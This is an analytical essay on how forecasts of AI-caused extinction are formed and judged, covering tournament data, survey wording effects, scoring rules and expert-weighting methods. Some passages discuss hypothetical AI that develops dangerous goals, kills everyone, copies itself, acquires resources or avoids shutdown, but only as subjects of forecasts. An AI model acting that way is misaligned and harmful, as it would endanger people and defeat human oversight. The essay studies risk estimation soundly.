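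Finally, FRI compared participants' accuracy on questions that could be scored with their opinions on extinction, because nobody can measure accuracy on extinction. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 2%. Skilled forecasters might give answers between 1% and 4%, while unskilled ones give anything from 0.1% to 40%, with as many too low as too high. The two groups would have the same median, and skill would not correlate with the size of the estimate, even though the skilled forecasters were much closer to the truth. To detect this, we would need to know whether accurate participants agreed with one another more than inaccurate ones did. Even that agreement wouldn't prove them right, because people with similar habits can share a mistake.

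People who cite forecasters' records usually want to use them to choose between high and low estimates. The tournament shows that we can't do this with the participants' short-run accuracy so far, but it doesn't show that skill fails to transfer.

### Why faster AI progress doesn't settle the risk

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but that doesn't necessarily mean they also underestimated the risk of extinction, or that we should trust the experts instead.

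Part of this is reasonable. If powerful AI arrives sooner, there is more time before 2100 for it to do harm and less time to prepare. But the benchmarks don't test anyone's views about what powerful AI would do. If we assume that AI can't cause extinction until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), the estimate has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI).

Most of the benchmark evidence concerns the first part. After the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for people who answered this survey, so the first row differs slightly from the figures for all participants.

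| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

Dividing the superforecasters' first figure by their second suggests that they saw about a 22% chance of AGI by 2070. This is a rough estimate because medians don't divide exactly and the second question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. If the surprises in AI led them to raise that chance to 50%, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to 0.5%. If they became certain that AGI was coming, it would rise to 1%, which is still half the experts' estimate made without assuming AGI.

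Most of the disagreement therefore remains even if we assume that AGI is coming. The experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. When FRI instead asked people to assume an enormous jump in economic growth, the experts' estimate was still three times the superforecasters'.

A defender of the experts could reply that the superforecasters may expect too little change of every kind, as they did on the benchmarks. If so, their 1% is too low as well. This is a fair worry, but the same habit made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. We again face the reference-class problem, because we would have to know whether extinction is more like the benchmark results or the climate forecasts.

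More recent forecasts don't suggest that experts have raised their estimates of disaster as AI has progressed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and 2% by 2050. AI experts in the XPT had estimated 0.35% and 5%. The newer estimates came from different people and may use a different definition of catastrophe, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

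### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. FRI can then use known outcomes to test whether participants who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight. It also plans to see whether participants who do well over the longer period have different views about extinction, and to repeat the comparison with the questions that resolve in 2050.

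Many of the questions will cover new topics, such as employment in rich countries, the software industry's share of the American economy, and global temperature. That should reduce the influence of any single surprise, like the rise of language models.

Morris points out that the answers to the short-run questions will help settle the dispute about extinction only where people who fear extinction and people who don't predicted different results. For instance, both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the actual number won't help us judge who is right about extinction.

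The superforecasters and experts disagreed more about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Suppose you think each group is equally likely to understand AI better. If Bostrom affirms it, you should become 90% sure that the experts understand AI better. If he doesn't, your confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 52%, because both groups expected that outcome.

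Even a clear win for the experts would mainly be evidence about how soon AGI will arrive, unless people had said beforehand how that result would change their estimates of extinction. FRI wants to ask participants to revise their long-range forecasts in light of short-run results, which would show how closely they connect the two. If humanity survives until 2030, the extinction question for that year will barely help to separate the two groups. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.9999% and the experts 99.98%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.0002.

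## Surveys and stated reasons: how beliefs about AI extinction are formed

A volunteer in a quiz experiment recalls a fact or relies on a cue. A weather forecaster starts from how often it rains and adjusts for today's conditions. Calibration studies measured the errors these methods produce. If people arrive at a credence in extinction some other way, their errors could be larger, smaller, or of another kind.

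### The reasons people give

Each XPT team wrote up its main arguments. Hadshar found that the teams argued mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants listed nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that AI might need to succeed only once. The teams also speculated about AI's motives. It might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or it might find its resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

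Narayanan and Kapoor comment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone talks about superintelligent AI this way, and that the forecasters had no models or special knowledge that made their hunches better than other people's. That seems right about the arguments, but the write-ups don't show how anyone turned them into a number. FRI gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had a reason to write what would persuade others, which may not have been what persuaded them.

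Participants' recollections suggest they used a mixture of methods. One thought that perhaps an eighth of their group had put their own figures into a published step-by-step calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Another remembered a team-mate who held that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world, a belief that settles the question regardless of any argument about AI.

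### Two months of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, FRI followed the XPT with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by people who fund or study work on AI risk. FRI wanted to learn what the disagreement between the two groups consisted of. It picked the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't a finding.

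The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. In the project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
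| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why estimates changed so little.

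The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would far exceed human ability, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

### What events before 2030 could settle

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with one pair of participants.

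| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Existential catastrophe, current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Estimate if testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points if testers found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. If we give the finding a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is about one point, or roughly 5%, smaller than today's.

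The finding would still affect the concerned participant, whose estimate would move by 11 points depending on the result. But a person's current estimate is already the average of what they would believe in each case, weighted by how likely they think each case is. If both people had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, however much the result moved either of them (as long as the sceptic didn't end up more worried than the concerned participant). The expected gap shrinks here because the concerned participant thinks the finding is more likely than the compromise figure implies. The 5% therefore means that very little of this pair's dispute comes from different expectations about the finding.

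The same was true of the other near-term questions, so most of the disagreement had other sources. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of it to general outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually fail. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves. Either starting point can serve as a cue, like those in the quiz experiments, but nobody has had a chance to learn how reliable it is for something like AI.

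People also differed in whose opinion would move them. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether leading alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates. Such a change would not move the median sceptic at all. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants were probably reasoning that if people they trust changed their minds, good new evidence must have appeared, rather than promising to follow their friends. Even so, each side would discount evidence that convinced only the other.

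### How people put numbers on unique events

Having an opinion about AI is different from expressing it as a probability. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, studied how people put probabilities on events that could happen only once. They asked 39 people online for the probability of one event, of another, and of both together.

When people estimate the probabilities of two events and of both happening, their estimates are consistent only if the probability of both is no higher than that of the less likely event. It also can't be so low that the probability of neither is negative. For example, if someone gives 70% and 75% to two events and 40% to both, the probability of neither is 100 − 70 − 75 + 40, or −5%.

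People broke these rules on 56% of trials. On average, they gave a 15% chance that the United States would open its borders to everyone, a 46% chance that it would make English the official language, and a 26% chance that it would do both, although doing both can't be more likely than opening the borders. Khemlani and colleagues argue that people picture each degree of belief as something like a length and, when combining two, often settle on a value between them because multiplying takes more deliberate effort. People did somewhat better when they had already given figures for the separate events, breaking the rules on 51% of trials instead of 62%.

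If someone estimated the chance of extinction by averaging the chances of the events it depends on, the result could be far too high. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that AI surpasses people this century and a 10% chance that AI develops goals that would lead it to kill everyone. Averaging gives a 50% chance that both happen, but the chance of both can't exceed 10%.

A second experiment, with 18 people, compared percentages with a seven-point verbal scale from "impossible" to "certain". People broke the rules on 68% of numerical judgments and 34% of verbal ones. Khemlani and colleagues had predicted this difference because small slips seldom change the verbal category. Some of the errors therefore come from converting a vague belief into an exact figure. To show how loosely a belief and a figure can be connected, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade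 Commission, who described her views as techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

People still broadly agreed on which events were more likely, so they must have been drawing on some shared knowledge. They were also ordinary online workers who spent seconds on each question. The participants in FRI's collaboration were much more careful. On a different but related test, Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop only 2% of their conditional forecasts as logically incoherent. Forecasts in the XPT were apparently less consistent. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

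Even careful people's forecasts can be unstable. The collaboration's participants considered how they would react if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030. When concerned participants thought about this for about ten minutes, it was among the results that would worry them most. When they spent about an hour, the median participant said it would make them less worried. Individual answers ranged from a 6% to a 90% chance of existential catastrophe. Either reaction can be reasonable, since a visible disaster might provoke strict regulation. But if an hour's thought can reverse someone's answer, a calibration curve for their quick answers may not describe their considered ones.

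### Percentages, odds and wording

How researchers ask about extinction can change the answers far more than any correction for overconfidence would. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then asked the same sample again, this time giving examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and having people complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

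FRI changed two things at once, asking for odds and adding examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Someone who has just read about lightning may give a number of similar size. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same examples as percentages, or by asking for odds after examples of more likely events, such as rolling a five with a die.

Surveys with identical wording can also produce very different answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes how Spencer Greenberg asked the same question in two surveys of more than 200 people each and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. He offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. In an earlier survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who believed the risk was one in a million had to overstate it.

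AI researchers know far more about the subject, but wording affects their answers too. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in several ways. The median was 5% when the question was about advances in AI generally, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is one way in which advances in AI could cause the disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Different groups answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* puts the median among AI researchers at "around 5-10%", a range no wider than the gap between the medians for these two wordings.

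The same survey shows a much larger effect on forecasts of AI's abilities. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a 69-year gap.

Published estimates may also anchor people's forecasts. The background material for the XPT listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated published figures of around 10% as the most alarming estimate they could respectably give. Superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so it can't have anchored everyone.

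Effects of this size make it hard to correct an extinction estimate with a calibration curve. Before correcting the public's answer, we would have to decide whether that answer was 2% or 1 in 30 million. Quiz experiments rarely have this problem, because although format affects answers there too, it doesn't usually change them by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Long chains and long lists

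One participant in the collaboration noticed that sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose extinction requires four things, each with a 30% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Now suppose survival requires four other things, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves 59% for extinction. Each of these figures sounds moderate, and someone could accept them all until they noticed that 0.8% and 41% don't add up to 100%. At least one of the lists must include an unnecessary step or a wrong probability. Anyone who has calculated the risk in only one of these ways can check it by trying the other.

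Carlsmith's calculation is the best-known chain of probabilities. It gives a 65% chance that building powerful, planning AI becomes feasible by 2070, 80% that people have strong incentives to build it, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems then seek power in damaging ways. The product is about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would require further steps, at 5%.

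A chain like this can push an estimate too low if people judge each step on its own. Four steps at 50% give 6%, but if each later step rises to 80% once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is 26%. People may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Ten steps that each deserve 99% give 90%, but someone who never puts a step above 90% gets 35% at most. One XPT participant suspected that people who can't picture a step clearly drift towards 50%. Their answer would then depend mostly on the number of steps, with three steps giving 12.5% and six giving 1.6%.

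A list of routes to disaster has the opposite effect, because only one of them has to happen. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total of 9.6%, and ten give 18%. Anyone unwilling to put a newly imagined route below 1% or 2% can reach a high total by thinking of more routes. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI's staff describe a similar worry, a "Heisenberg effect" in which asking people to think about a tiny probability makes them overrate it. One sceptic in the collaboration complained that concerned people found it much easier to imagine catastrophic futures than benign ones.

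The XPT allows a rough check on whether lists had this effect on superforecasters. If naming causes inflates estimates, the estimates for separate causes of extinction should add up to more than the estimate for extinction overall. In Hadshar's figures for 2100, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and some of the difference may be for causes that nobody listed. Still, there is no sign in these figures that naming causes raised the superforecasters' estimates. The comparison doesn't cover the other participants, or the different ways people imagine AI itself could cause extinction.

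### Who ends up with an opinion

People who publish estimates of extinction risk often work on AI or forecasting because of beliefs that bear on the answer, whereas people don't join quiz experiments because of their beliefs about the quiz questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes the extinction estimates too high. They say people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and those around them keep reinforcing that belief. In the smaller AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They suspect forecasters have a milder bias, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and worry about extinction may draw people to forecasting.

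Selection can have a large effect on a field's estimates even if no individual reasons badly. Imagine that 1,000 people hear the arguments, and 200 of them settle on a 30% risk while 800 settle on 1%. If the 200 are ten times as likely to make AI risk their career, they will make up 71% of the field. The median estimate in the field will be 30%, although the median among everyone who heard the arguments was 1%.

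This example explains how a field could come to agree, but not whether it is right. The 200 may have been the ones who understood the arguments. People who study volcanoes probably also worry about them more than average, and we don't conclude from this that their estimates are too high. But unlike extinction, eruptions happen repeatedly, so volcanologists who exaggerate the risk can find out.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that people who want governments to restrict AI have to justify their high estimates, while nobody is using low estimates to demand restrictions. That is a reasonable position on the burden of proof in politics, but it doesn't help someone deciding what to believe, because underestimating the risk would also be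 an error.

Similar pressures can also push estimates down. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone may refuse to build it, which would leave the companies with people who worry less. Their careers, and often their money, depend on AI being safe enough to sell. Superforecasters earn that title largely on questions where dramatic change is rare, and may find it embarrassing to predict the end of the world. The XPT teams noted that the risks sound strange, which could discourage people from spending money on reducing them. Intelligence analysts' forecasts show that fear of blame can make experts too cautious, and fear of ridicule might likewise lead experts to lower their estimates.

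Researchers have hardly measured these pressures in either direction. FRI noticed that the sceptics in its collaboration spent more time on each question and met more deadlines. Early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. If such differences in temperament influence the estimates, two people could read the same evidence and keep disagreeing for reasons that neither would give in an argument.

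### Whether the measured errors still apply

As in a quiz, people forming these credences rely on generalisations from past cases and turn a feeling of confidence into a number. But they also have to choose which generalisation fits, decide whether to list steps towards extinction or towards survival, and judge arguments that nobody has tested. Each of these judgements can change the answer severalfold, and none is needed for a quiz question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur. So there is little reason to expect error rates from quizzes, such as 15 points of overconfidence, to hold for questions about extinction.

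The direction of the error could still carry over to questions about extinction if the cause is the same. One possible cause is that people fail to think of ways they could be wrong. In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, volunteers became better calibrated after writing down reasons for and against each answer. If people also neglect opposing reasons when they think about extinction, those who are very sure of either outcome are probably too sure.

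The 2023 collaboration is evidence against this explanation, at least for people who know the debate well. Its participants spent weeks hearing and restating the opposing case, which is far more thorough than writing down reasons, and they barely changed their views. If ignorance of the other side's reasons had been making them overconfident, the exercise should have brought their views closer together. The explanation may still be right for people who have heard only one side.

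Another possible shared cause, which fits the collaboration better, is that people pay too much attention to how striking evidence is and too little to how reliable it is, as Griffin and Tversky found. Someone can understand an opposing argument perfectly and still misjudge how much weight arguments of that kind deserve. Several participants accused the other side of this mistake. Sceptics said that long theoretical arguments have a poor record, and concerned participants said that sceptics put too much weight on historical patterns that may not apply to AI. If both accusations are fair, both groups are too sure of their starting points, and each should move some way towards the other.

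Researchers could test this on questions that will be resolved. The XPT collected written reasons as well as forecasts. When more of its questions resolve in 2030, FRI could sort the forecasts by whether people relied on a past frequency, a chain of argument or a list of scenarios. It could then compare how well calibrated each kind was on the same questions.

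## Judging forecasters where no outcome can be seen

Sorting forecasts by how people arrived at them would show which methods work on questions with known answers, but extinction will never be one of those questions. Some critics say that even an enormous record on other questions couldn't show who exaggerates the chance of rare disasters. We can check this claim with arithmetic.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerator

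In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, while G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that we can't detect this kind of exaggeration.

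Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε, which happens on a share ε of the questions. On those questions, G's expected Brier penalty exceeds F's by (ε − *p*)², which averages ε²/3. The average gap over all questions is therefore ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. The same average for the logarithmic score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck easily hides gaps this small. The variance of F's score on a single question is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and 0.039 under the Brier rule. If *V* is that variance and *d* is the gap, each forecaster must answer about

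*N* = 2 × 1.645² × *V*/*d*²

questions, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. The result is about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor get lower figures because they keep only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and drop the constants.

But in their example F and G answer different questions, so G can score better just by getting easier ones. If both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, where luck affects both equally. We then need only the variance of the difference between their scores on one question, which is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 for the Brier rule. If this variance is *v*, the number of questions needed is 1.645² × *v*/*d*².

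| Questions each forecaster must answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000–140,000 | 80,000–100,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100–1,400 | 800–1,000 |

(The lower figures treat luck as a bell curve, and the higher ones allow for its being lopsided.)

So roughly 100,000 shared questions are enough, or roughly 1,000 if all the events are rare. In the last row, the true probabilities of 1,000 questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. G answers 1% every time and so predicts ten events, but only about five happen.

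A larger exaggeration takes fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million the same way would take about 30,000 questions.

So we can still catch people who exaggerate rare events, provided that we ask them all about the same long list of rare and largely unrelated events. Ordinary tournaments don't do this. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, but that figure is for general accuracy. Unlike F and G, real forecasters also disagree about common events, and those disagreements would bring back much of the noise that the shared questions removed.

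A good track record on other questions doesn't show that a forecast of extinction is accurate. Someone could be accurate about a thousand floods, coups and bank failures and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about the risk from AI. To rely on their record, we would have to assume that their accuracy about events like floods carries over to AI, which is the reference-class problem again.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score penalizes the opposite error without limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover. They infer that people who are unsure of a risk should report the higher end of their range. This doesn't follow, because under a proper rule the best report is the average of the range. If you think a risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, you should report about 1%, which is your credence. In orders of magnitude,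 that is close to the top of the range, but not because the score rewards exaggeration.

### Why nobody can score extinction

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if someone applies the penalty whatever happens. Suppose your credence in extinction is *q* and you state *p*. If humanity dies out, nobody marks your forecast. The only Brier penalty you can ever receive is *p*², which you receive if humanity survives, so your expected penalty is

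(1 − *q*)*p*².

This is smallest at *p* = 0, whatever *q* is, and so is the logarithmic penalty, −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Someone who believes the risk is 30% and wants the best possible score should therefore report a risk of zero.

Betting has the same problem. A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to its owner, so its market price would be close to zero even if every trader thought extinction likely. People can partly get around this by paying in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person pays back more in 2050 if humanity is still here. At a 10% risk, a repayment of $111 would be fair before interest. Spread over 24 years, though, a 10% risk adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to the interest rate, and ordinary differences in borrowing rates could hide it. Such a bet could at best reveal what the two people believe, not which of them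 was right, because the only result anyone can observe is the sceptic being repaid.

The surviving records are also one-sided, because people can check a forecast about human extinction only if it hasn't happened. Like the rule that nothing will change, a forecast of zero probability will have been right every time someone can check it, whatever the true risk.

Researchers can score forecasts of disasters that leave survivors, and forecasts on the near-term cruxes that FRI's participants looked for, but neither kind of forecast is about extinction itself. Researchers have therefore tried judging forecasters by their answers to other questions and by how well they predict one another.

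### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and governments often need expert estimates of things that nobody can measure in time, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the classical model, a way to decide which experts to listen to. It has since informed decisions about nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the procedure.

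1. Each expert gives three figures for every quantity: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. Some of the quantities are the real targets. Others are test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will.
2. For the test questions, the analyst counts how many true values fell into each of the four intervals that the three figures create. In the long run, an accurate expert would have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them there.
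3. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with perfectly accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. If *sᵢ* is the observed share in each interval, *pᵢ* the expected share and *n* the number of questions, the analyst calculates 2*n* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*) and looks up the probability in a standard table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).
4. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
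5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the weighted combination its best score on the test questions.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the targets.

Here is an invented example with ten test questions and a cutoff of 0.05.

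| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 77% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 23% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, and six of the ten true values fell outside them. Now suppose the target question is whether the sea will rise by more than a metre this century, and the experts give probabilities of 10%, 40% and 90%. The plain average is 47%, and the weighted average is 17%.

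The whole drop from 47% to 17% depends on the assumption that whoever did best on the test questions is also the best judge of sea level, which the model doesn't test. The model does assume less than it might, since it uses the test results only to rank the experts and doesn't change their individual figures. Colson and Cooke avoid the word "calibration" because engineers take it to mean adjusting the experts as one would an instrument.

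### Does the weighting work?

Experts differ in how accurate their ranges are. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts did badly enough for a conventional statistical test to reject the hypothesis that their ranges were accurate.

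To check whether weighting helps, researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and then score the combination on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and trying every possible split. The performance-weighted combination did better than the equally weighted one in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than one time in a thousand. In the larger set, the weighted combination did better in 42 of 49 studies.

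The weighted method did better overall on the held-out questions because its narrower ranges were considerably more informative. Its average accuracy score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. For single best guesses, the weights account for only a small part of the method's advantage. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method did. Averaging their full ranges with equal weights removed most of that excess, and the weights cut the remaining error by only about an eighth. Even that overstates their benefit, because the weights were derived from the same questions.

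Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts who did well were only lucky or less tired that day. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each "expert" was a random mixture of real ones, and did this 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were pure luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

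This is good evidence that a ranking can carry over from some questions to others in the same field. It also fits the laboratory finding that overprecision is more consistent within a person than other kinds of overconfidence, since an expert whose ranges are always too narrow would do badly throughout the panel. But the analyst chose both sets of questions in these tests, and both had known answers. Colson and Cooke say that researchers can rarely observe the real targets, which is why they consult experts. Cooke and colleagues warn that the results might not extend to the targets if something peculiar to the test questions caused the differences between experts.

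### The critics

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly, and whether the method works on new questions. To answer the second, Clemen removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. The weighted combination did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

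Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing questions one at a time is unfair to the weighted method. Each removal gives more weight to whoever was wrong about the missing question, as a later example illustrates. Two experts say that a coin has an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was removed. If a head is removed instead, the combined forecast for heads falls to 32%.

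Cooke instead split the questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. The weighted combination won 20 of the 26 comparisons. It would win at least 20 by luck about once in 200 times. (Cooke's own figure, 0.0012, is the chance of more than 20.) The two halves of a study share experts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 26 separate trials would be. Still, I find the objection to Clemen's test convincing, and the later results favour the method more clearly.

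Because the model puts so much weight on calibration, it can also undervalue people who are very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but are too cautious in their numbers. Cooke describes two rain forecasters who each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. When the first says 35%, it rains 35% of the time, and the first is just as accurate at every other level. When the second gives any figure below 50%, it never rains, and when the figure is above 50%, it always does. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke takes this as a reason not to choose experts by such scores, because the second forecaster is badly calibrated. But most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would want the second forecaster.

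Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts is worthwhile. Cooke complained, in a reply of the same title, that they had not used public data on expert performance in their evaluation. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the question. A useful experiment would set the weights on one kind of question and score them on a very different kind. Splitting a panel's test questions at random can't do this, because both parts come from the same list.

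Cross-validation doesn't determine which test questions to use, so for extinction someone would first have to choose them. In the XPT, questions about AI benchmarks would favour the AI experts, and questions about climate technology would favour the superforecasters. The experts' median for AI extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If we gave the experts three quarters of the weight, the average would be 2.3%. With the weights reversed, it would be 1.0%.

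### Reciprocal scoring

The other substitute requires no known answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing good forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. The XPT used this kind of incentive for its long-range questions.

Predicting other people's forecasts can lead forecasters to the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But they could also agree on a less accurate one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work.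 Once they have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs. Now suppose that Anna always does the careful work, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure. Then only 500 million can win them the prize.

A small model shows what else the method needs. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with strength α and about matching the others with strength π. The best forecast is then

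(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others)/(α + π).

If everyone's information is unbiased, the two estimates in the formula are the same, and the forecaster has no reason to misreport. If the forecaster thinks the others are biased, the estimates differ. Someone who believes a risk is 1%, expects the others to say 3%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth will report 2.5%.

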